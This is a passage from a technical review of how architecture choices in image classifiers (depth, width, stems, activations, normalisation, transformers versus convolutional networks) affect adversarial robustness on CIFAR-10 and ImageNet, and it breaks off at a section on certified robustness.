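The standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was at most 0.31 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these gains. Clean accuracy also rose, which is unusual for a change that improves robustness. The gains depend on the order in which the changes are made. One of the two stem changes adds 2.49 points to an otherwise standard ResNet-50, but both together add only 1.03 once the depths and widths have changed.

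### Depth and width

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) report the best-known result on depth and width in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. They took WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer Wide ResNet with three stages of five blocks, and tried 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage. They adversarially trained all 125 resulting networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

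Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and networks with about 20 million differed by about six points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best one had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and reached about 54% robust accuracy. The standard design, which has twice as many parameters, reached about 52% and ranked 45th. Reducing the last stage's width to 40% worked as well as reducing its depth and gave an even smaller network. Reducing depth or width in the earlier stages generally lowered robustness.

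Huang, Wang and colleagues explain this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to its input. For a plain network with random weights, they derive an upper limit on its expected value:

L ≤ ∏ⱼ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

Here hⱼ is the number of units in layer j and σⱼ is the spread of its weights. Wider layers make every factor larger, and extra layers add factors. But a network needs a certain capacity to fit adversarial examples, so the best design is a compromise.

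The formula can't be the whole explanation. Halving the width of 30 consecutive layers lowers the limit by a factor of about 33,000, while the measured differences in robustness are a few points. The formula also implies that cuts in any stage should help, but only cuts in the last one did. Huang, Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much PGD could actually change the output relative to the change in the input. Narrowing the first stage reduced this ratio inside that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing the last stage reduced it for the whole network, they conjecture, because that stage is closest to the output. However, removing the last stage altogether lowered robustness by two points.

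In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) then doubled all the widths of their best design and compared it with a standard Wide ResNet of about the same number of parameters. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the new design scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher, depending on the training method. But it needs about twice as much compute, 19.1 billion operations per image compared with 9.6 billion. They also tested a larger standard network that needs 18.6 billion operations. The new design scored 53.23% and the larger network 52.63%, so at nearly equal compute the advantage was only 0.6 points, although the new design had about half the parameters.

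Huang, Lu and colleagues ran a much larger study of over 1,200 adversarially trained networks. They too found that adding blocks or channels doesn't by itself make a network more robust and that the last stage should be small. They recommend splitting the blocks across the three stages in the ratio 2:2:1 and the widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1. For a fixed amount of compute, robustness rose as they made the network deeper and narrower, peaked when the ratio of the total number of blocks to the sum of the widening factors was about 7:3, and then fell quickly.

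They also redesigned the standard Wide ResNet block, which has two convolutions of equal width. Their version reduces the number of channels before the main convolution and increases it again afterwards, applies the activation function before each convolution, and splits the main convolution into smaller ones, each feeding into the next. In their largest network, the new block raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 56.78% to 60.48%. Splitting the main convolution contributed the most, about two points.

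The resulting family is called RobustResNets. They were compared on CIFAR-10 with standard Wide ResNets that had the same training and used about the same compute. Under AutoAttack, the smallest RobustResNet scored 54.42% and its Wide ResNet counterpart scored 51.66%. The largest scored 56.29% and its counterpart 52.80%. The RobustResNets had only a little over half as many parameters. The scores are averages over three training runs, and the comparison is among the best-controlled evidence that architecture affects robustness.

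On ImageNet, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, a forerunner of *Robust Principles*, trained more than 150 networks with about as many parameters as ResNet-50. Changing the depths of its four stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1 raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 33.33%. In *Robust Principles*, they turned this into a rule that works for any number of stages: divide each stage's width by its depth and average the results, leaving out the last stage. For ResNet-50,

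(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32

and for the revised network,

(36/5 + 72/8 + 140/13) / 3 ≈ 9

The most robust tenth of their randomly sampled networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Networks with ratios near zero trained unstably.

Changes that each improve robustness don't necessarily work better together. In *RobArch*, three changes to the widths inside the blocks each raised robust accuracy, to 31.26%, 32.09% and 32.04%. Combining all three gave 31.04%, lower than any one alone.

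### The first layer

The first layers of ResNet-50, called its stem, shrink the image to a quarter of its height and width. They consist of a 7×7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time and a pooling layer that keeps only the largest of neighbouring values. Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches that don't overlap, and some recent convolutional networks have copied this. A patch stem is a convolution whose step equals the width of its window, so researchers can move gradually from one design to the other.

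Peng and colleagues tested 4×4 patches. With a step of four pixels, so the patches didn't overlap, robust accuracy was 31.68%. It rose to 32.41%, 32.83% and 33.20% as they shortened the step to three, two and one. Keeping the 7×7 convolution but moving the second round of shrinking into the first stage gave 33.08%. They conclude that overlapping patches and less aggressive shrinking both help. Even the non-overlapping patches beat the original stem's 30.59%, so the pooling layer seems to have been the weakest part of the old design. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels raised robust accuracy by 1.47 points and added only about 10,000 parameters.

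One result in *RobArch* is a reason for some caution about all these ImageNet comparisons. When the stem's convolution window shrank from 7×7 to 3×3 or 5×5, the network lost all its robustness. The cause was the training method, which saves time by using one-step attacks. A network can learn to resist these without resisting multi-step attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. An architecture can therefore score badly in such a study because it doesn't suit training with one-step attacks, and might do better with full adversarial training.

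### The dispute over activation functions

The standard activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU, which multiplies x by sigmoid(x), has a similar shape, but its slope changes smoothly. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the case for smooth functions to a 2020 study by Xie and colleagues. The argument is that adversarial training uses gradients to build its attacks, and a smooth function gives better gradients.

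The results on ImageNet fit this. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in a standard ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy from 30.59% to 34.07%, and GELU, another smooth function, reached 33.12%. Versions of SiLU with an adjustable shape did slightly worse than plain SiLU. Reducing the activation layers in each block from three to one lowered average robust accuracy to 24.84%.

Huang, Lu and colleagues disagreed, finding that with basic adversarial training, smooth functions did not beat ReLU in most of their comparisons, across three datasets and many network sizes. With a longer recipe that also averages the weights over the course of training, SiLU did better than ReLU. They also found that smooth functions worked properly only when weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every update to keep them small, was not applied to the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers.

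In *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, a supplement to *Robust Principles*, Peng replies that leaving those parameters out is the correct implementation, as several popular code libraries do. On this view, the disappointing results for smooth functions came from a flaw in the training recipe. That explains why the functions were so sensitive, but it probably doesn't settle the dispute, because Huang, Lu and colleagues found the best weight decay setting for each function before comparing them, and ReLU still did better in most of the comparisons under basic training.

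Some algebra shows why this detail could matter so much. SiLU belongs to a family of functions with an adjustable sharpness α:

f_α(x) = x · sigmoid(αx) = f₁(αx) / α

At α = 1 this is SiLU, and as α grows it approaches ReLU. The second equality means that sharpening the function has the same effect as enlarging its input and then shrinking its output. If weight decay shrinks the scale of the normalisation layer just before the activation, SiLU receives inputs closer to zero, where it is almost a straight line, so the network loses part of its nonlinearity. ReLU doesn't have this problem, because it has the same shape at every scale.

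Yu and colleagues measured this sharpness by the function's largest second derivative, which is α/2 for the family above, and varied α from 1 to 50 in three related families. They trained ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet with three adversarial training methods and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose with sharpness, peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and then fell. The three families gave nearly the same curve when the largest second derivative was below about 15, so sharpness mattered more than the exact formula.

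SiLU's largest second derivative is 0.5, well below this range, and ReLU is the limit of infinite sharpness. If the curve is right, SiLU and ReLU are on opposite sides of the peak, so it's not surprising that which one does better depends on the training recipe. Asking only whether a function is smooth was probably the wrong question. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, so the height of any single point is uncertain, but the same pattern appeared on both CIFAR datasets and with all three training methods.

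Their explanation is that too little curvature limits what the network can express, while too much makes the loss change sharply when the weights change, which earlier work had linked to worse robustness on new images. A measure of this sharpness was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. The algebra also fits this explanation. Where a normalisation layer comes directly before the activation, the network can imitate an activation of any sharpness by adjusting the parameters on either side, so changing α mainly changes which weights training finds. The activation function seems to help much more by making adversarial training effective than by damping perturbations, so the best value may shift with the training recipe.

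Other smooth functions may help too. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compares ten functions with ReLU. One of them, CeLU, replaces ReLU's flat half with an exponential curve. It had higher clean and robust accuracy than ReLU when the PGD attacks ran for many steps.

### Squeeze-and-excitation blocks

A squeeze-and-excitation block lets a network turn whole channels up or down depending on the image.

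1. Average each channel over the whole image, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Pass these numbers through a small layer that has r times fewer units than there are channels. This r is the reduction ratio.
3. Expand the result back to one number per channel, between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply every channel by its number.

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale a network's channels, usually improve clean accuracy under ordinary training. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that adding them to a large network lowered accuracy under PGD from 57.49% to 56.87%. They suspected that the blocks suppress or amplify some channels too strongly. When they added a connection that carries the unscaled channels around the block, accuracy rose to 57.86%. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues got a gain of 2.05 points from blocks without that connection.

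Peng and colleagues suggested that the reduction ratio explained the difference, since Huang, Lu and colleagues had tested the ordinary block only at r = 16 and they themselves used r = 4. To check this, they varied r in a 22-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The supplement lists the results under AutoAttack:

| Reduction ratio | None (no block) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
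| Robust accuracy | 48.38% | 49.14% | 49.13% | 49.11% | 48.89% | 48.20% | 47.44% |

A high ratio does hurt, but the ratio can't explain why the two studies disagree, because at r = 16, where the other study found a loss, this one found a gain of half a point. The networks also differed in size and block design, but with effects this small, either explanation is hard to confirm. On CIFAR-10, the block makes little difference whichever study is right.

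### Normalisation

Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. For each channel it subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation s, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

y = γ · (x − μ)/s + β

After training, μ and s are fixed, and the normalisation layer multiplies any change in its input by γ/s. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ is 1, a perturbation grows tenfold. Limiting how much the convolutions can magnify a perturbation may therefore achieve little if the normalisation layers magnify it again.

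Experiments in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) support this. Networks without batch normalisation were more robust, but noticeably less accurate on the test set and harder to train. Replacing the layer hasn't worked well either. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that batch normalisation beat three alternatives under adversarial training. One of those alternatives, instance normalisation, computes the mean and standard deviation separately for every image. In *RobArch*, it made training so difficult that robust accuracy fell to 8.54%.

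Removing just one of the three normalisation layers in each block is more promising. Peng and colleagues found that removing the first layer raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 31.61%, while removing the last lowered it to 29.59%. In a network that already had their other improvements, removing the first layer added only 0.4 points.

### Testing thousands of designs

Studying one component at a time can miss the effects of combining components. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) instead tested every design in a well-known collection built for neural architecture search, the automated search for good networks. Each network repeats a small cell with six connections, each of which is a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, an averaging operation, a copy of the input or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but many are equivalent, leaving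 6,466 distinct networks.

Across 408 designs with the same number of parameters, mean robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 20% to 41%. This would mean that rearranging the same parts can double a network's robustness.

However, all these networks had only ordinary training. The mean also covers four attacks at many budgets, some as small as 0.1/255, where even a fragile network classifies many images correctly. At 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget, no design in the collection scored above 54.02% against Auto-PGD, the strongest of the four attacks. The range of 20% to 41% therefore describes how quickly undefended networks fail as the attack grows and isn't comparable with the AutoAttack scores of adversarially trained networks.

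Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, retrained the same 6,466 designs adversarially, with three runs on each of three datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. When the designs were ranked by robustness to PGD at 8/255, the rankings after ordinary and adversarial training had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The designs that look most robust after ordinary training are therefore often not the best ones to train adversarially.

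Clean accuracy after ordinary training was a much better guide, with a coefficient of 0.97. This is partly because the collection includes many designs that can hardly learn anything, and these rank low on every measure. The order differs more near the top, but the practical difference is small. The best design reached 48.2% under PGD. A search guided only by clean accuracy found designs averaging 47.8%, and the same method guided by robust accuracy reached 48.1%.

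In both datasets, the most robust cells stack several convolutions and avoid putting a lone convolution on the direct path from the cell's input to its output. In the adversarially trained set, the best choice for that path was usually a plain copy, which makes the cell resemble an ordinary residual block.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, argue that adversarial training hides what the architecture contributes, and that researchers should search for robust architectures without it. Their evolutionary search produced a convolutional network that, with ordinary training only, reached 93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47% under a one-step attack. They say they chose this weak attack because stronger ones would probably push every candidate's accuracy close to zero, making it impossible to choose between them. After adversarial training, the network reached about 40% under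 AutoAttack, while an ordinary ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training scores 49.97% in *Robust Principles*. The training recipes differ, but the comparison gives little support for choosing architectures by how they perform without adversarial training.

### Compared with better data and training

Huang, Lu and colleagues write that architecture can matter as much as the choice of adversarial training method. That is fair if "method" means the loss. In the 2021 study by Huang, Wang and colleagues, switching between three losses moved a standard Wide ResNet's AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 by up to 2.7 points, about as much as a good redesign. More data has a much larger effect. Peng and colleagues tested a 70-layer Wide ResNet, with and without their design changes, on CIFAR-10 alone and with extra images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are robust accuracy under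 AutoAttack:

| Training data | Standard design | Revised design | Gain from the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 50.19% | 52.13% | +1.94 |
| With 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | +1.31 |
| With 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | +0.38 |

The generated images and the longer training that came with them added about 20 points to the standard design. The redesign added less than two points, and with the most data its gain was smaller than the test's standard error of half a point. The 71.07% result was the best on RobustBench at the time, but later networks have scored higher.

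RobustResNets show a similar decline. The largest one beat a standard Wide ResNet by 3.5 points with basic training and by 1.0 with the best recipe that used no extra data. But in a 28-layer Wide ResNet, the changes by Peng and colleagues helped about as much with better training, adding 3.51 points with standard adversarial training and 3.45 with a million generated images. With two other losses, the changes added only 0.31 and 0.51 points, so the range of "1–3 percentage points" that *Robust Principles* gives for CIFAR is slightly too high at the lower end.

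The gains on ImageNet are larger. With full adversarial training, the revised design raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 34.96% to 44.14% for ResNet-50, from 39.78% to 46.26% for ResNet-101, and from 42.00% to 48.94% for a large Wide ResNet, which also had fewer parameters than before. Clean accuracy rose by four to six points in each case. However, Peng and colleagues matched the networks by parameters, not by compute. Moving blocks to earlier stages, where the grids are larger, makes a network do more arithmetic with the same number of parameters. Accounting for this extra compute shrank the advantage of the 2021 design on CIFAR-10 to 0.6 points. Extra compute may also explain some of the improvement on ImageNet.

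## Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Soon after vision transformers (ViTs) became competitive with convolutional networks on ImageNet, researchers began to report that they also resisted attacks better. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on networks that other teams had already trained, none of them adversarially. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images:

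| Network | Type | No attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | Transformer | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% |
| Swin-S | Transformer with local attention | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | Patches, but no attention | 73.8% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 70.0% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
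| ShuffleNet | Convolutional | 69.4% | 6.1% | 0.0% |

A budget of 0.001 allows each colour value to change by only about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale. Saving the attacked image in an ordinary file would erase the attack, because values are rounded to whole levels. At ε = 0.01, still below the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, no network kept more than 0.1% accuracy.

The networks also differed in much more than their use of attention. ViT-S/16 has 49 million parameters and was pretrained on 14 million images before its ImageNet training, while ShuffleNet has 2 million parameters and had no extra data. The extra data may not explain much, because two convolutional networks pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images kept only 6.5% and 8.1%. Attention doesn't explain the results well either. Swin-S, which uses attention, did worse than ResNet-18, and MLP-Mixer did much better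 without it. Sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, put one version of ViT-B/16 ahead of another by 20 points.

Shao and colleagues attributed the transformers' lead to the kind of detail each network relies on. They split PGD's changes into low frequencies, which vary smoothly across the image, and high frequencies, which vary from pixel to pixel, and applied each kind separately. With a budget of 0.01, ViT-B/16 kept 55.8% accuracy under the low-frequency changes and 33.4% under the high-frequency ones. A 50-layer residual network kept 59.0% and 3.3%, so its weakness was mostly in fine detail, such as edges and textures. Putting convolutional layers in front of ViT-B/16 raised its clean accuracy to 84.0% but lowered its accuracy under the high-frequency changes to 7.3%.

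This is good evidence about how the networks fail under an ordinary attack, but weaker evidence about the worst case, because Shao and colleagues filtered the changes after PGD had found them. An attacker restricted to low frequencies from the start could probably find more damaging changes.

### Matching size and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that the early comparisons had matched neither size nor training. They compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) with DeiT-S, a vision transformer (about 22 million). They trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and the clean accuracies were 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. Under attack at ε = 0.001, accuracy fell to 17.8% for ResNet-50 and 22.1% for DeiT-S. At 4/255, it fell to 0% for both.

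They then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255:

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer initially led ResNet-50 by nine points under AutoAttack. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use, eliminated the lead.

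Given these results, the early comparisons don't show that transformers are robust by design. Transformers led at a budget of 0.001, but most of that lead disappeared when the networks had similar sizes, and all of it disappeared at a standard budget. As with the thousands of designs that Jung and colleagues tested, small differences between networks without adversarial training mostly reflect how quickly the networks fail, not what each architecture can learn from adversarial training.

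Bai and colleagues describe the change as giving ResNet-50 the transformer's training recipe, but the activation function is part of the architecture. Their result therefore shows that a network can match this transformer without attention, not that architecture is irrelevant. The size of the gain may also depend on the training, since Peng and colleagues gained only 2.5 points from the same change to ResNet-50.

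Shao and colleagues defend comparing separately tuned networks because a shared training recipe may favour one architecture. Bai and colleagues' experiments support that concern. The transformer DeiT-S lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy when trained with ResNet-50's recipe, and ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser used for the transformer. Even the transformer's own recipe failed at first, giving about 4% robust accuracy under a five-step attack. Introducing its strong data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) gradually over the first ten epochs raised that to about 44%.

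Augmentation also explained a gap under an attack that pastes four textured patches over up to 10% of the image. With ordinary training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which resembles the attack because it pastes part of one training image into another. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix alone raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised it to 52.4%.

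### Modern networks on ImageNet

ResNet-50 predates vision transformers, and convolutional networks have since borrowed from them. ConvNeXt is a redesigned ResNet with larger convolution windows, GELU, a different kind of normalisation and a first layer that cuts the image into patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested many adversarially trained networks on the same 5,000 images, using AutoAttack at 4/255. The ResNet-50 with GELU from Bai and colleagues scored 35.5%. A small ConvNeXt scored 44.4%. Another team had trained it for about as long, also with one-step attacks, and it needs only about a tenth more computation per image than the ResNet-50.

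The redesign may therefore account for up to nine points, though the training recipes differed in other ways. The redesign combines several changes, so the comparison doesn't show which ones matter. Peng and colleagues also gained about nine points in total by making changes to ResNet-50 one at a time, without adding attention.

Singh and colleagues then trained small versions of ConvNeXt and ViT themselves, with 22 to 29 million parameters. They also replaced the patch-cutting first layer with a few small, overlapping convolutions. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

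| Training, each row adding to the one above | ConvNeXt, patches | ConvNeXt, convolutions | ViT, patches | ViT, convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

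Better training added 11 to 14 points to every network, far more than the gap between the two families. It can also change which family leads. With convolutional first layers, ConvNeXt leads in three rows, but the transformer leads by two points in the row where both start from ordinarily trained weights.

With the full recipe, the convolutional first layer improved the transformer's result by four points and added about 3% more parameters. But Shao and colleagues had found that with ordinary training, putting convolutional layers in front of ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 27.7%. A likely reason is that networks trained the ordinary way use these layers to pick up fragile fine detail, which adversarial training discourages. Here too, relying on tests of undefended networks would have led to the wrong design choice.

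Singh and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of attention. They trained a variant of ConvNeXt that processes patches as a ViT does but uses convolutions in place of attention. With the patch-cutting first layer and the full recipe, the variant scored 44.2% and the ViT 44.0%. With convolutional first layers, the variant scored 45.9% and the ViT 48.1%. Attention therefore added roughly zero to two points.

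Convolutional networks and transformers still score similarly at larger sizes. At just under 90 million parameters, the best ConvNeXt from Singh and colleagues reached 56.3% accuracy under attack and their best ViT 54.7%, while a Swin transformer from another team reached 56.2%. With 5,000 test images, the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points. Feeding a ConvNeXt images 256 pixels wide instead of 224 raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3% without retraining, even though the attacker could then change more values.

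Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report results for two of the strongest networks on RobustBench's ImageNet list. Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters, has 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with 198 million, has 78.8% and 60.1%. Both were trained for 300 epochs with similar recipes, so this is close to a matched comparison. Swin-L's robust accuracy is 2.2 points higher, but each score was measured on 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The two designs have also become more similar, since Swin restricts attention to local windows, much as a convolution uses only nearby pixels.

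Convolutional networks still lead on CIFAR-10. RobustBench ranks a Wide ResNet first among unmodified networks, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Bunzel's benchmark reports 75.28% for the same network with an extra operation, MeanSparse, added after training. An adaptive attack using BPDA has since lowered that figure to 73.10%, so MeanSparse no longer appears to help.

### Fine-tuning with little data

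Many people who need a robust classifier fine-tune a pretrained network on a small dataset of their own rather than train one on ImageNet from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 19 architectures in this setting, using 40 pretrained networks. Some of the architectures are convolutional, some are based on attention and some are hybrids. The six datasets contain images of aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite views of land, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each.

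The researchers fine-tuned each network against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 in three ways: 50 epochs on all the weights, five epochs on all the weights, or 50 epochs on a new final layer alone. They did this with both the standard adversarial loss and TRADES, a loss that rewards accuracy on unaltered images and penalises any change in the network's output under attack.

They tested the resulting 1,440 classifiers on unaltered images, on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow. This gave 7,200 measurements, though 1,440 are of accuracy on unaltered images and another 1,440 are of accuracy against the type of attack used in training.

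With 50 epochs on all the weights, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on labelled images came first overall, followed by two versions of a hybrid. A convolutional network was also the best choice on each of the six datasets. But pretraining matters so much that the overall ranking can mislead. The published scores add up accuracy over 30 combinations of dataset and test, so dividing by 30 gives an average. These are the averages with TRADES for three architectures of 80 to 90 million parameters:

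| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.7% | – | 41.7% |
| Larger ImageNet collection | 66.0% | – | 30.7% |
| Larger collection, then ImageNet | 56.7% | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| Images with captions | 64.7% | – | 42.8% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 55.4% | – | 30.9% |

ConvNeXt-B beats the plain ViT-B by at least 13 points in every row, but it doesn't clearly beat Swin-B. In the only row that includes both, Swin-B has the higher average, while ConvNeXt-B is barely ahead on the study's main ranking, which counts how many of the others a network beats on each test. The study included seven pretrained versions of ConvNeXt-B and one of Swin-B, so ConvNeXt-B had more chances to come first.

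The ranking also depended on the training loss. The winning ConvNeXt-B averaged 66.0% with TRADES but 53.3% with the standard loss, for which Swin-B had the highest average, 55.9%. Switching from the standard loss to TRADES raised one small hybrid's average from 20.1% to 52.8%. Convolutional and hybrid networks generally gained more from TRADES than attention-based ones did.

With less fine-tuning, networks that had already been adversarially trained did best. Two convolutional architectures took the top four places after five epochs, while a DeiT-S came first when only the final layer was fine-tuned. Neither approach came close to full fine-tuning, and the best networks averaged about 20% and 30%.

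The study tuned every configuration separately, which makes it fairer than benchmarks that use a single setting throughout. However, each configuration had 140 minutes of computing for tuning, so slower networks got fewer trials. All of them were trained with the same light augmentation, which may have hurt the transformers, since the DeiT-S in Bai and colleagues' experiments overfitted without stronger augmentation. The results cover networks of 5 to 90 million parameters trained on very little data. The study acknowledges that attention-based networks may do better at larger sizes, citing *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024).

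### Attacks not seen in training

Adversarial training against one kind of attack may give little protection against another. Most of these networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ1 limit instead caps the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels drastically. In 2023, Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 and tested them against all three kinds. In the worst-case column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack:

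| Network | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ1, PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
| VGG, an older convolutional network | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
| Swin | 41.31% | 26.58% | 30.47% | 25.04% |
| ViT, 4-pixel patches | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| PVTv2, a transformer, 4-pixel patches | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| PVTv2, 1-pixel patches | 46.58% | 23.47% | 24.76% | 21.10% |

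ResNet is more accurate than the transformers with 4-pixel patches against the attack used in training, but its worst-case accuracy is less than half of theirs. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend to overfit the training attack. But patch size seems to matter at least as much as attention. With 1-pixel patches, PVTv2 behaves much more like a convolutional network, gaining eight points of accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and losing 12 in the worst case. In a hybrid network, replacing all the attention stages with convolutions lowered worst-case accuracy only from 30.3% to 27.6%.

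Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparse weights, meaning that many of their weights are close to zero. Their argument starts from a linear classifier and its Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Low complexity limits the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. Adversarial training can raise the complexity by up to

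ε · Θ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training images and Θ is a limit on the ℓp norm of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, d^(1 − 1/p) is about 55 if p = 2 but only 1 if p = 1. A limit on the ℓ1 norm, which favours sparse weights, therefore removes the dependence on image size.

Sparsity may contribute to robustness, but it can't account for most of the differences between networks. About 65% of the ViT's weights were close to zero, compared with 15% for ResNet. On ImageNet, where both networks had more than 90% of their weights near zero, the ViT's lead in worst-case accuracy shrank from 15 points to under five. But another transformer, CvT, had sparser weights than VGG (21% against 12%) and a worst-case accuracy of only 8.8%, far below VGG's 25.3%. Pushing ResNet's weights towards zero during training gained only about two points.

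Singh and colleagues found a similar split on ImageNet, again after training against ℓ∞ attacks alone:

| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU, from Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| DeiT-S, from Bai and colleagues | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional first layers | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional first layers | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

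ResNet-50 and DeiT-S tied only under the attack they were trained against. Under ℓ2 attacks, DeiT-S was more than twice as accurate as ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-B came much closer to ViT-B but still trailed it by seven points under ℓ2 attacks and nine under ℓ1.

The first layer again made a large difference. In the small ConvNeXt trained for 300 epochs, replacing patches with convolutions raised ℓ2 accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%, while ℓ∞ accuracy rose by less than a point. Singh and colleagues leave the reason open. The effect of attention is also unclear. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that several well-known comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks measure performance without analysing what attention does during adversarial training.

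Reznik and colleagues tested four robust networks, two transformers and two convolutional networks, on generated images that one network put in one class and a second network put in another. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The networks matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agreed with each answer. But neither type of network was clearly closer to human judgement. By comparison, the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

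## Can an architecture guarantee robustness?

Robust accuracy measured with an attack can fall whenever someone builds a better attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change below a stated size alters the network's answer for a particular image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks designed to supply such proofs, and stresses that a network can be robust without being certifiable, or certifiable without being robust. An adversarially trained network may resist every known attack but offer no way to prove its robustness. A linear classifier can be certified exactly for every image, because a simple formula gives the image's distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

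A certificate guarantees that a network will give every nearby image the same label as the original, but that label may be wrong, such as "truck" for a cat. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius.

Exact proofs of robustness are impractical for large ordinary networks. But if the designer knows in advance that the network's Lipschitz constant is small enough, running the network once on an input is enough to prove robustness around that input.

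### Holding each layer to a bound of 1

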